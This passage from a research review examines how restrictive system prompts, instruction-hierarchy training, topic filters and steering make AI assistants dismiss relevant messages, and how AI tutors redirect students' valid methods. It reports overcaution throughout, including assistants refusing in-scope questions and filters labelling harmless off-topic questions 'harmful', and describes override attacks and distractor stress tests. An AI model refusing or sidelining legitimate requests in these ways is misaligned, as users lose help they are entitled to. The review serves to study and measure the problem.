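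Those disguised questions count for half of the refusal rate, even if an operator's real users would rarely send anything like them. If the score counted only the plain questions, Qwen-3 235B would get about 99 and GPT-4o mini about 78. On these figures, a clinic with mostly honest patients should strongly prefer Qwen-3. A company that expects constant attempts to misuse its assistant might reasonably choose GPT-4o mini if it can tolerate the dismissals. Both would learn much more from the separate rates than from the combined score.

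### Adding the prompt one part at a time

Lei and colleagues came closest to testing the prompt itself by splitting it at its headings into eight parts and adding them one by one. In MediScheduler's prompt, the parts are an opening description, the primary role, allowed behavior, forbidden behavior, rules against manipulation, the fixed apology, examples and a summary.

All five models in this experiment accepted fewer in-scope questions with the full prompt than with the opening part alone. Mistral 24B fell from 90.57% to 71.73%, and the other four lost between 3 and 6 points. With only the first four parts, Mistral still accepted 87.52% of in-scope questions and refused 98.48% of the plain exam questions. Adding the last four parts lowered its acceptance of in-scope questions by almost 16 points and raised its refusal of plain exam questions by little more than 1 point, but it also raised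 its refusal of disguised questions from 31% to 77%.

The list of forbidden subjects only slightly reduced Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions. Most of the drop came with the text that followed the list, so a clinic could plausibly keep its list and cut some of that text. Lei and colleagues call the effect of longer prompts on in-scope questions marginal, which is fair for the other four models but not for Mistral.

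The smaller losses may not mean much. With the full prompt, Qwen-3 30B accepted 71% of in-scope questions in this experiment but 85% in the main English results, so differences of a few points could come from the set-up. The experiment also added the parts in one fixed order, so it can't separate the effect of a part's content from the effect of a longer prompt. It also has no loose prompt for comparison, because even the opening part restricts the assistant. In MediScheduler's prompt, for example, that part tells the assistant to work strictly within administration and scheduling.

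### The missing middle

The most important limit of *OffTopicEval* is still that it largely leaves out adjacent messages, since all three annotators had to agree on every in-scope question and the plain out-of-scope ones came from exams. The 99.81% for Claude Opus 4.1 therefore shows only that the model can tell what belongs to its task when everyone agrees on it.

Some of the out-of-scope labels are doubtful too. A small model checked each exam question against one randomly chosen assistant, but Lei and colleagues then used the question for all 21. One of those assistants, CareCompanion, helps patients prepare for medical visits and manage their medicines, and the exam subjects include nutrition and clinical knowledge. If the small model had checked a nutrition question only against the banking helper, the check would not have shown that the question was closer to CareCompanion's work. Some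 of the "failures" to refuse may therefore have been reasonable answers, which affects the refusal rates but not in-scope acceptance.

### Whether stronger obedience changes either error

Developers can also train a model to give the system prompt more weight, usually with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instruction the model follows when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which is whether a model does what a given instruction asks. Models that obey the system prompt more closely should give fewer off-task answers, but they might also dismiss more messages they should engage with.

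Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, built a test called RealGuardrails from 14 real system prompts for custom assistants. They edited the prompts for clarity and added a rule to each telling the assistant to stay on task. In 239 handwritten tests, the user's message either fits the prompt or conflicts with it. Another 504 tests use distractors, worked examples of unrelated tasks such as translation. GPT-4o passed 65% of the handwritten tests and 55% of the distractor tests. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, passed 83% and 82%.

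GPT-4o mini passed only 48% of the distractor tests, even though it refused almost all of the plain exam questions in *OffTopicEval* and over a third of the in-scope questions. A model can evidently refuse too many questions that belong to its task and still be easy to lead off topic.

RealGuardrails is a poor measure of mistaken dismissal because a second model grades each reply only on whether it follows the prompt's rules. An assistant that needlessly refuses a legitimate request may break none of them. The grading also relies on a strict reading of the prompt in at least one case close to the assigned task. The prompt limits an assistant to helping with sales emails, and a user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Apple's Tim Cook. Mu and colleagues count writing the email as a failure. That is defensible, but the user did ask for a cold email, and some operators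 wouldn't mind the assistant writing it.

They also used TensorTrust, a set of tests from an online game that covers both errors. The system prompt contains an access code, and the model should grant access to a user who gives the code and to nobody else. Mu and colleagues first trained models on example conversations, then added preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favor the better one. The results varied:

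- In Llama 3.2 3B, preference training raised resistance to users without the code from 38% to 74%, but cut acceptance of the correct code from 92% to 66%.
- In Llama 3 8B, it raised resistance from 45% to 63%, and acceptance slipped only from 93% to 91%.
- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, improved on both after the two kinds of training together. Resistance rose from 50% to 76% and acceptance from 73% to 85%.

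Stronger obedience can therefore make models less helpful to legitimate users, but it doesn't have to. The effect seems to depend largely on what the training examples contain, as a later OpenAI study found. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between a higher-priority instruction and messages that an attacking model wrote to override it. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on the RealGuardrails distractors and from 0.82 to 0.89 on the handwritten tests. Needless refusals became rarer on one test and hardly changed on another.

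The training data included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the prompt says is not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness score in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Its resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. The model probably learned to refuse whenever it saw a password, a shortcut the team had designed these examples to prevent. A clinic's model could learn to refuse whenever it sees the name of a medicine, though *IH-Challenge* tested needless refusals with secrets such as PINs and passwords, not with topics.

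Guo and colleagues also tried a method similar to the reminder, repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message. This helped the original GPT-5-Mini but slightly reduced its general ability. Once they had trained the model, add-on defenses of this kind helped only a little and reduced general ability more, and some made the model worse on both measures. An operator who adds emphatic reminders to a newer model may therefore be trying to solve a problem that the developer has already dealt with.

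The training method also appears to matter. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a form of preference training that produces about half as much over-refusal as the standard form. In one variant of its model, refusal depended on whether the prompt had a structured layout, regardless of the instructions' rank. A prompt's layout has little to do with whether a message is relevant.

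Training on conflicts may be the wrong preparation for adjacent messages. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) improves obedience on four benchmarks by training models on instructions that can't both be followed. In one example, the system message says to put the user's text inside XML tags, and the user says to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. But the patient who asks about a blood thinner isn't trying to override the clinic's instructions.

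Guo and colleagues' hierarchy rule handles this case well in principle. The model starts with all the replies that the highest-priority instructions allow, then narrows them to those that also satisfy the user. It sets the user's instruction aside only if no reply satisfies both. "Please ask the dentist before Tuesday" respects the clinic's limit and gives the patient something useful, so a model that follows the rule has no reason to dismiss the question. But the model must recognize that such a reply exists, and it can learn which instruction takes priority in a conflict without getting better at recognizing when instructions are compatible.

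### Isolating the effect of the wording

A comparison of loose and tight prompts for the dental clinic could start with four versions, all given to the same model:

1. The prompt names the clinic but gives the assistant no particular task.
2. It says that the assistant helps patients with appointments.
3. It says that the assistant must discuss only appointments.
4. It adds to the third version that patients should call the front desk about anything else that could affect a visit.

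Neutral text, such as the clinic's opening hours, could keep the four prompts equally long. None of them should contain a fixed apology or rules against manipulation, because Mistral's results suggest that these may themselves cause refusals. The experimenter could later add these and the reminder, one at a time. The reminder needs one version that gives the model the option to refuse and one that doesn't.

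Researchers would test each prompt with the same messages, some clearly in scope, some adjacent and some clearly out of scope. They would send each message several times per prompt because a model's replies vary. People who know the clinic's purpose would decide in advance what a good reply to each message must do, and would grade the replies without knowing which prompt produced them.

Suppose a model dismisses 20 of 200 adjacent messages under the first prompt, 24 under the second and 70 under the third. The first 20 would come from the model's general caution, such as about medical subjects, and the word "only" would account for most of the rest. If the fourth prompt lowered the number to 30 without increasing off-task answers, the clinic could fix most of the problem with one sentence. If the number stayed near 20 under all four prompts, rewording the scope would do little for the patient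 on warfarin, and the clinic would need a different model or a person at the front desk to read the messages.

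## Does training on off-topic examples teach a model what is relevant?

Training on off-topic examples makes a model much better at declining requests that are far from its task. It is less clear whether the model learns which messages are relevant when its instructions don't mention them, because the examples include hardly any messages of that kind. If a better prompt doesn't solve the problem, an operator can fine-tune the model on off-topic examples or put an off-topic filter in front of it. The results of both methods depend on which messages people labeled as off-topic.

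### How NVIDIA built its training dialogues

The best-documented examples come from the chip maker NVIDIA. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, had language models write nearly all of the data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposed 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as health, banking and travel. One scenario was scheduling an eye exam.
2. For each of the 540 scenarios, it wrote a "topical instruction," which is a long system prompt. The eye-exam instruction tells the assistant to find clinics, explain the types of exam, remind patients to bring a list of their medicines, and send anyone with worrying symptoms to a professional.
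3. A model wrote two on-topic conversations per scenario, for a total of 1,080 dialogues with about ten user turns each.
4. The model then wrote five distractors for each dialogue and chose where to insert them.
5. After every distractor, the team inserted the same reply: "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario."

The team made one version of the dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open-weight model.

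In the team's example of a distractor, an assistant has just confirmed a flight and the user asks, "How do I get my pilot's license?" The question is about aviation, but the answer could not affect the booking. A traveler might instead ask whether a passport that expires next month is still valid for the trip. That question also goes beyond booking, but an invalid passport could make the ticket useless. Refusing the first question is good practice for an assistant with one job, but it teaches the model little about how to handle the second.

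The on-topic turns have a similar gap. The model that wrote the dialogues had to cover every aspect of the instruction, so its simulated users mostly raise things the instruction already covers. In the eye-exam dialogue, a patient mentions being sensitive to light, and the assistant suggests telling the optometrist. The dental clinic's assistant should treat the blood thinner the same way, but the eye-exam assistant had been told what to do about symptoms. The training data therefore show the model answering what the prompt lists and refusing what it doesn't. A model could fit these data almost perfectly by learning the strict view, without considering what the operator wants.

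Sreedhar and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed refusal with replies that lead back to the task. When a customer arranging a wire transfer asks how banks choose security questions, the assistant says that these questions protect the customer and returns to resetting the password. This is friendlier than the fixed refusal, and it does no harm when the question is idle. But the assistant acknowledges what the customer said without using it, and it would be bad for an assistant to treat a patient's correction of the clinic's address the same way.

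### What the trained models refused

The team kept banking out of the training data and used it for the test. Two experts in dialogue systems wrote five distractors for each of 20 banking conversations, while the on-topic turns remained machine-written. These are the results in percent:

| Model | On-topic turns kept | Distractors caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no added training | 99.7 | 52.5 |
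| NVIDIA's 43B model, before training | 99.1 | 10.1 |
| NVIDIA's 43B model, trained on GPT-4 data | 99.5 | 74.7 |
| NVIDIA's 43B model, trained on Mixtral data | 96.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 100 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral data | 99.5 | 81.0 |

These models are all old now, but the gains are large. The training also held up in long conversations. Before it, the 43B model engaged with 22% of distractors at the first turn and 86% at the ninth. Afterwards, it engaged with at most 2%. The data didn't make a model less helpful in general either. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, a 15B model scored 7.42 with the data and 7.26 without it. But MT-Bench doesn't confine a model to one job, so it can't detect mistaken dismissals.

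The 43B model trained on GPT-4 data caught 99.2% of the distractors that GPT-4 wrote, but only 74.7% of those that people wrote, which were closer in meaning to the turn before them. This suggests that the model had partly learned to measure how far a message's meaning is from the conversation. That works well for obvious changes of subject, such as to pilot's licenses, but less well for subtler ones.

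Some of the human distractors are arguably relevant, though. In one conversation, a customer closing a bank account asks how many transactions are pending. The test counts this as a distractor, but an uncleared payment can complicate closing an account. In another, a customer disputing an error on a credit report asks which errors people with a similar profile usually report. Both questions look like adjacent contributions. A model that refuses them gets credit for catching a distractor, so the 94.9% may include some mistaken dismissals.

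### Whether bad labels caused the extra refusals

The 43B model refused more on-topic turns when trained on Mixtral's data than when trained on GPT-4's. The published precision and recall imply roughly 23 refusals in about 700 on-topic turns with Mixtral's data, and about 3 with GPT-4's.

Bad labels may explain why the Mixtral-trained model caught more distractors but also dismissed more good messages. Sreedhar and colleagues reviewed the distractors and found that Mixtral had often offered on-topic turns as distractors. Any such turn left in the training data is paired with a refusal, so the model is trained to refuse a message it should answer.

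The evidence is far from proof. The team used another model to filter out many of the bad labels but didn't report how many remained. Even if every label were right, Mixtral's distractors may have been closer to the task than GPT-4's, which could make a model quicker to refuse. The best counterevidence is that Llama 3 8B, also trained on Mixtral's data, kept 99.5% of on-topic turns. The difference of about 20 refusals could also be partly chance, since they all came from the same 20 conversations.

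Researchers could test the effect of wrong labels directly by relabeling 5%, 10% or 20% of the on-topic turns in the GPT-4 data as distractors, then training the same model several times on each version. If the model refused more on-topic messages as the share of wrong labels rose, the labels would be the cause.

Training can make a model reject more off-topic requests without making it reject more relevant ones. Yunis and colleagues compared a restrictive prompt with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal representation of requests it should reject. For two groups of permitted tasks, circuit breakers raised the rejection of unfamiliar tasks from 42% to 79% and from 28% to 96%. The model still rejected about 10% and 16% of permitted requests, the same as with the prompt alone. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the rejected examples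 were varied. But their tasks were as different as judging a movie review and summarizing the news, so the more varied examples only covered more kinds of plainly irrelevant requests.

### When off-topic becomes "harmful"

NVIDIA used the Mixtral version of the dialogues to train its commercial topic-control filter. If an operator assigns a persona such as a banking assistant, everything outside the persona's domain is off-topic by default, according to the filter's documentation, *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-Topic-Control*. The only risk listed there is that the assistant may engage with off-topic content. The documentation lists F1 and accuracy as its measures but gives no scores. NVIDIA's page for the hosted version, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, gives none either, so an operator can't learn from either page how often the filter blocks good messages.

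Other NVIDIA work treats relevance as a form of safety. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reuses the 1,080 dialogues, counting on-topic turns as safe and distractors as unsafe. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a safety filter from November 2025 that was also trained on these dialogues. In its example, a customer thanks a technical support assistant for help with a printer and asks which stocks to buy, and the filter labels the question "harmful."

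The prompt in that example forbids investment advice, so declining is right. But an operator may want to redirect someone who asks about stocks and block someone who asks how to shoplift, which is harder when both requests have the same label. The shared label could also encourage developers to treat extra refusals as extra safety, even when the model refused a message in which a patient mentioned warfarin.

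The published scores don't settle how these filters handle relevance. In Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), *Safety Through Reasoning*, adding the topic dialogues to a filter's training raised its average F1 on custom safety policies from 0.871 to 0.893. False alarms lower F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but F1 doesn't give the share of harmless messages the filter blocks. The policies also covered matters such as tax advice and violent language in games, which differ from an assistant's scope.

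NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 3%, 6% and 0.1% for the newer filter on three collections of questions about images and documents. NVIDIA assumed that all the questions were safe. No operator had confined an assistant to one job in those tests, so they can't show how the filter would treat an unlisted but relevant message.

### Singapore's off-topic filter

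Asking a model to judge whether a user turn is on-topic, instead of replying to it, can itself change the model's errors. When Sreedhar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge step by step whether each turn fit the scenario, it caught 57.6% of the human distractors, up from 52.5%, but it also rejected 3.1% of on-topic turns, up from 0.3%.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency built a dedicated filter and has used it internally since September 2024. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* defines it as a function

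*F*(*S*, *U*) → {0, 1},

where *S* is the system prompt and *U* is the user's message. The result is 1 if the message is off-topic for that prompt and 0 otherwise. Because the prompt is one of the inputs, an operator can change the assistant's scope without retraining the filter.

Developers rarely have real messages before launch, so the agency had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half on-topic and half off-topic. The team varied the domains, lengths and languages, and worked mainly with about 17,000 of the pairs. It trained two kinds of classifier:

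- A bi-encoder converts the system prompt and the message separately into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Further trained layers then compare them.
- A cross-encoder reads the prompt and the message as one text, so it can relate particular words in the message to particular words in the scope.

The table shows how these and some simpler methods did on 17,201 synthetic pairs. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are off-topic. Recall is the share of off-topic messages that the method flags.

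| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic messages | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to refuse off-topic messages | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of embeddings, no training | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The untrained similarity measure missed more than half of the off-topic messages, so the trained classifiers must use more than distance in meaning. But that doesn't show that they recognize purpose. The agency suggests that they pick up stylistic cues, and GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs. On pairs written by another model, Llama 3.1 405B, precision fell to 0.97 for both classifiers, and recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. Typical off-topic examples, such as a request for a Python program sent to a health policy assistant, are also easy to recognize.

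### How many good messages a filter blocks

Precision depends heavily on the share of messages that are off-topic, which may be far below half for a real assistant. GPT-4o mini with only an instruction to refuse is the clearest example of the problem. Suppose it receives 1,000 off-topic and 1,000 on-topic messages and blocks 910 of the off-topic ones, for a recall of 0.91. If those are 85% of everything it blocks, it blocks about 1,071 messages in total (910 / 0.85). The other 161 are on-topic, which is about 16% of the on-topic messages.

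Now suppose that 10,000 real messages arrive and 5% are off-topic. There are 500 off-topic messages and 9,500 good ones. If the same error rates apply, the results are:

| | GPT-4o mini with an instruction | Trained cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic messages blocked, of 500 | 455 | 495 |
| Good messages blocked, of 9,500 | about 1,526 | about 95 |
| Good messages as a share of all blocked | 77% | 16% |

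Despite its precision of 0.85, GPT-4o mini would turn away more than three good messages for every bad one. The cross-encoder does far better, but because its precision of 0.99 is rounded, it could block anywhere from roughly 50 to 140 good messages.

The calculation assumes that the test set was evenly balanced and that real messages are as easy to classify as synthetic ones. The 5% is only an illustration, and a public chatbot that attracts pranksters could see a much higher rate. The published figures are also inconsistent, since a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.91 give an F1 of 0.88, but the agency reports 0.91. If the recall is a misprint and the true figure is 0.98, the model would block about 17% of good messages, which is close to the original estimate.

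The average also doesn't show which good messages the filter blocks. Suppose 300 of the 9,500 good messages are adjacent contributions, and the cross-encoder blocks half of those but only 1% of the rest. It then blocks 242 good messages and accepts the other 97.5%. The operator would see a high acceptance rate even though half of the patients who mention a medicine or a wrong address get a refusal.

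The Singapore filter also gives a probability that a message is off-topic, and the operator sets the threshold at which the filter blocks it. A lower threshold catches more off-topic messages but also blocks more relevant ones. The agency's user studies led to typical values between 0.4 and 0.6, while OpenAI's example for its own check uses 0.7.

As with an assistant's own decision to take up a message, the right threshold depends on how bad it is to block a relevant message compared with letting an off-topic one through. A threshold of 0.5 is right if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.7 is right if blocking a relevant message is about 2.3 times as bad. These thresholds are only right if the filter's score is the true probability that a message is off-topic among those the operator receives. The Singapore scores matched the observed frequencies well on balanced data. If only 5% of real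 messages are off-topic and nothing else changes, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 7%, and the operator would need a threshold of 0.95 to block only messages that are more likely off-topic than not. The agency notes that organizations often tune the threshold on real messages, which could correct much of this mismatch.

OpenAI's check is harder to assess because its documentation gives no accuracy figures. In the sample output, the confidence is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.7, but the check did not flag the message. The 0.85 may be the check's confidence in its verdict, whether or not it flags the message, or the sample may be wrong. An operator needs to know which is true before setting the threshold.

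### Configurable refusal by steering

Developers can also change a model's behavior by altering its activations, the internal values it computes while processing a message. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering to Say No* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They treated one school or university subject as in scope and other subjects as out of scope. The training and test sets each had 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions.

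They ran the model on out-of-scope questions with and without the word "Sorry" added after them. The average difference in the activations gave them a direction associated with refusal. They then trained a small extra network to push the activations for out-of-scope questions in that direction and leave those for in-scope questions alone. A penalty called the orthogonality term made the network less likely to push both in the same direction.

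Across four models and six choices of subject, human evaluators found that the steered models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and 0% to 10.5% of in-scope ones. The table compares three methods (steering, a restrictive prompt and fine-tuning) for three of the 24 combinations of model and subject. Each cell gives the refusal rate for out-of-scope questions, then for in-scope questions.

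| Model and permitted subject | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, biology | 0 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 95 / 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, math | 18 / 35 | 23.5 / 2 | 97 / 9.5 |
| InstructBLIP, art theory | 7.5 / 6 | 98 / 46.5 | 85 / 2.5 |

When a prompt limited LLaVA to math, it refused math questions about twice as often as other questions. Fine-tuned InstructBLIP had the highest refusal rate for art theory, but it also refused nearly half of the questions it should have answered.

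When Yang and colleagues removed the orthogonality term from LLaVA's training, the model refused 80.5% to 100% of in-scope questions, depending on the subject. It refused 93% to 98.5% of out-of-scope questions, about the same as before.

Steering with the orthogonality term gave better control than the alternatives, at least for these small, older models and with little training data. But each test question belonged to a named subject, and none was like a biology student's question that depends on some chemistry. The low over-refusal rates therefore can't show that steering preserves relevant contributions from adjacent subjects.

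### Telling purpose from familiar wording

Some filters explicitly measure how far a question is from a set of documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the embedding of each question with those of the passages it retrieves from its documents, and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. This is a reasonable way to spot questions that the documents can't answer, but it could also reject an engineer's report of a hazard that nobody has written about.

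Researchers could test whether a trained model has learned more than this by keeping the message and system prompt the same and changing only the facts that make the message relevant. Suppose a dental patient writes, "I just had a big breakfast." This hardly matters before a routine cleaning, but the dentist may have to postpone an extraction under sedation. Since only the appointment differs, an assistant that ignores the breakfast before a cleaning but refers the patient to the dentist before sedation is using the purpose of the visit. If it dismisses the message both times, it may just be reacting to the mention of food.

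The Singapore filter's only inputs are the system prompt and the latest message. If the booking appears only in an earlier turn or the clinic's records, the filter must give both patients the same score and so fail this test. NVIDIA's topic-control model processes the whole conversation and could in principle distinguish the two patients.

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a compliance filter. Its developers kept sensitive keywords and changed the wording that showed whether someone was making an innocent inquiry. An untrained model still assigned a probability of violation above 0.88, while the trained filter assigned 0.003 to innocent inquiries and 0.992 to attacks. A filter can therefore learn not to flag text just because it contains sensitive keywords, although distinguishing an inquiry from an attack is a different task from judging relevance.

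Better training examples would need to include relevant messages that the prompt doesn't list. *BARRED* (2026) has a model write borderline cases for a given policy and then has other models debate the label. If they don't agree on the intended label, the first model tries again. This should produce harder examples than the pilot's license, but it may also discard the messages whose relevance is most disputed. People who know what the operator wants would have to label those.

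Even perfect labels can't fix a badly described scope. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a language model classified 96 of 4,500 in-scope requests to a virtual assistant as out of scope. It treated "sorry i missed that" as an apology, when the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself. In another case, the model applied the category's description correctly, but the description was too narrow. More off-topic examples might not prevent the first error, and they wouldn't correct the description that caused the second.

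The most informative experiment would train two copies of the same model on NVIDIA's dialogues and give one of them additional examples. These would be relevant messages that the instructions don't list, from domains such as travel and health, with replies that take them up or refer the user to someone who can help. Researchers would then test both copies on messages from banking customers. If the copy with the extra examples helped the customer who asked about pending transactions, and still declined a question about the history of the Federal Reserve, it would have learned something about relevance that carries over to a new domain. If it improved only in travel and health, it would probably have learned a longer list of familiar topics.

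## Do AI tutors set aside students' own valid methods and questions?

AI tutors often steer students away from valid methods, according to the study that tests this most directly. A tutor that does this may be following its own preference or a model answer that its operator supplied, and the evidence for both explanations is fairly good. A topic limit wouldn't explain it, because a student who proposes a way to solve the exercise is already on topic. The evidence on whether topic limits make tutors dismiss students' questions is thin.

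### When a teacher should follow the student

Responsive teaching means building on a student's own reasoning instead of immediately replacing it with a planned solution. Suppose a student finds 15% of 80 by taking 10%, which is 8, and adding half of that. A teacher who had planned to teach multiplication by 0.15 could ask how the student would find 17%, so that the student keeps the method and discovers where it becomes awkward. If the teacher just says "Good, now multiply 80 by 0.15," the student may conclude that their own method was wrong.

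*MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) reviews education research on when to introduce students to alternative methods. Comparing several ways to solve a problem can improve students' understanding and flexibility, but students may feel overwhelmed if a teacher presents the alternatives without guidance. Explanations also seem to work best when students are ready for them. This suggests that a tutor should usually help a student finish a workable method before introducing a better one.

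A tutor is justified in redirecting a student sooner if the student's method cannot work, or if the exercise is meant to teach a different one. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (Ma, Krone Martins and Lopes, 2024) gives an example from the University of California, Irvine. A student asked how to get the length of the text in a file, and the AI tutor suggested reading the whole file and using Python's `len()` function. This works for files of ordinary size, but the researchers rated the answer as bad because the project was meant to teach file pointers, which keep track of a position in a file. A tutor needs information about an exercise's purpose to determine which valid methods to encourage.

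### How MUSE tests a tutor

MUSE is a simulation in which a language model tutors a scripted student. Cen and Sonkar took 150 programming problems from a popular interview-practice collection and gave each three correct solutions. The "brute-force" solution is the slowest, the "optimal" one is the fastest, and the "suboptimal" one is in between.

Each conversation follows the same steps:

1. The student asks for help with a problem.
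2. The tutor either opens in its own way or asks a fixed question, "What's your current approach to the problem?"
3. The student offers a one-sentence idea, which is either correct or flawed.
4. The tutor replies.
5. The student submits a finished solution, and the tutor replies again.

The student's idea always belongs to a different solution from the one the tutor first favored. This makes the test demanding, because the tutor has to work with an approach it didn't favor. It also means the results probably overstate how often tutors would redirect real students, since many students would choose the tutor's favored approach themselves.

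A judge model, GPT-OSS 120B, reads the tutor's reply to the student's idea. It decides whether the reply guides the student toward one of the three solutions or gives general advice that would suit several. The Solution Support Rate is the share of conversations in which the reply either supports the student's own approach or gives general advice:

Solution Support Rate = (replies supporting the student's approach + replies giving general advice) / all conversations.

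Because the rate counts general advice as support, it probably overstates how often tutors take up students' ideas. "Think about what happens when the list is empty" may be useful, but a tutor could say it without having read the student's idea. However, the judge is instructed to prefer a specific solution over "general advice" when both labels could apply, which may make some neutral replies look like redirections. Cen and Sonkar report no check of the judge against human ratings, so it's hard to say how much these choices affect the results.

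### The Two Sum dialogue

In Two Sum, one of the 150 problems, the student gets a list of numbers and a target, and must find the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. If the list is 4, 8, 1, 6 and the target is 10, the answer is the positions of 4 and 6.

The brute-force solution compares each number with all the later ones. The suboptimal one sorts the list and works inward from both ends. The optimal one goes through the list once and stores each number in a hash map, a table with very fast lookups. When it reaches 6, it checks whether 4 is already in the map. For a list of 1,000 numbers, brute force may need almost 500,000 comparisons, while the hash map needs at most 1,000 lookups.

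In the sample conversation, the tutor, Llama 3.3 70B, opens by asking which data structure would let the student quickly look up the number needed to reach the target. This question points to the hash map before the student has proposed anything. The student then suggests comparing each number with the later ones. The tutor calls this "a good start," explains that it would be slow on large lists, and asks whether the student could store the numbers seen so far, which is nearly the same question as before.

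The student submits the brute-force solution anyway. The tutor confirms that it works and asks a third time about fast lookups.

The last reply is good teaching, because the student has finished and can see why a faster method would help. The middle reply is an example of acknowledgment without uptake, because it doesn't help the student carry out their idea, which was correct. Everything in the reply is true, though, and a teacher preparing someone for a job interview might well say the same.

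Cen and Sonkar also show a more responsive reply to the same idea, in which the tutor asks how the student would arrange the loops so that no number is compared with itself and the smaller position comes first. The student has to get both details right for the brute-force solution to work.

### How often the tutors supported the student

The four tutors were open-weight models. The table gives their Solution Support Rates.

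| Tutor | Correct idea, tutor opened directly | Correct idea, tutor asked first | Flawed idea, tutor opened directly | Flawed idea, tutor asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.336 | 0.534 | 0.347 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.472 | 0.589 | 0.514 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.459 | 0.413 | 0.279 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.380 | 0.507 | 0.418 | 0.419 |

Tutors supported students' correct ideas at rates of 0.336 to 0.472 when they had opened directly, and 0.459 to 0.589 when they had first asked for the student's approach. Even at the highest rate, about four in ten correct ideas received no support.

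When students' ideas were correct, asking first helped three of the four tutors, probably because they hadn't yet committed to a solution. It made no real difference for Llama, and when the ideas were flawed, Llama did much worse after asking. An operator can easily add an opening question, but evidently can't rely on it to make the tutor use the student's answer.

Low support for flawed ideas is easier to defend, since the tutor has to correct something. But each flawed idea in MUSE is a mistaken version of a working approach. In Two Sum, for example, the student proposes comparing each number only with the next one. The tutor could ask what happens if the two numbers that add up to the target aren't next to each other, which would fix the mistake and keep the approach.

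A preference for efficient code can't explain all of the redirection. When the tutors' opening replies pointed to a particular solution, it was most often brute force. Some tutors also moved students to a slower method after they had finished. Cen and Sonkar measure this by subtracting the share of replies that lead to a slower method from the share that lead to a faster one. Gemma scored 0.222 when it had opened directly and the student's idea was correct. It had guided 25.6% of those students toward a slower method, so it must have guided about 48% toward a faster one. A student with a working solution seems to gain little from being led to a slower one, unless the tutor presents it as a comparison.

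MUSE can't show whether redirection harms learning, because its simulated student submits the planned solution whatever the tutor says. A real student might give up the idea, ignore the tutor or learn something from being redirected. The study also covers only interview-style programming problems and doesn't test any of the leading commercial models.

### Training a tutor to build on the student's idea

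Cen and Sonkar then fine-tuned Gemma on about 640 conversations built from 120 of the problems. In each conversation, the tutor asks for the student's approach, helps the student develop it, and suggests a faster method only after the student has finished. They tested the trained model on the other 30 problems and repeated the procedure with three different random splits.

Support for correct ideas rose from 0.507 to 0.606, and support for flawed ideas rose from 0.419 to 0.596. The first gain is about three more conversations in every 30, so chance could explain part of it. The second gain is larger and more convincing. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the training replies and judged the results, so its judgments may have favored a model trained to imitate it.

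The result still matters to operators because it shows that fine-tuning can reduce dismissal as well as increase it. Models trained on the NVIDIA dialogues learned to refuse whatever departed from the scenario, whereas this tutor learned to work with student ideas it might not have chosen. It still failed to support about 40% of ideas, even though every training example showed the tutor supporting the student's idea.

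In another version, Cen and Sonkar listed all three solutions in the system prompt, both in training and in use, so the tutor had the student's approach on a list of valid solutions. Support was still about the same as without the list, at 0.568 for correct ideas and 0.619 for flawed ones. But the score for moving students to a faster method after they had finished a correct solution rose to 0.936, compared with 0.570 for the model trained without the list. The list apparently helped the tutor find the next method to teach, but didn't increase its support for the student's own method.

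### Where the redirection comes from

MUSE doesn't show that narrow instructions cause tutors to dismiss students' methods, because its system prompt sets a teaching style without limiting the topics or specifying which solution to teach. The prompt gives the model the role of a Socratic programming tutor, which teaches by asking questions. The tutor must not give code or name the algorithm in its first response, and it must ask exactly one leading question and wait for a reply.

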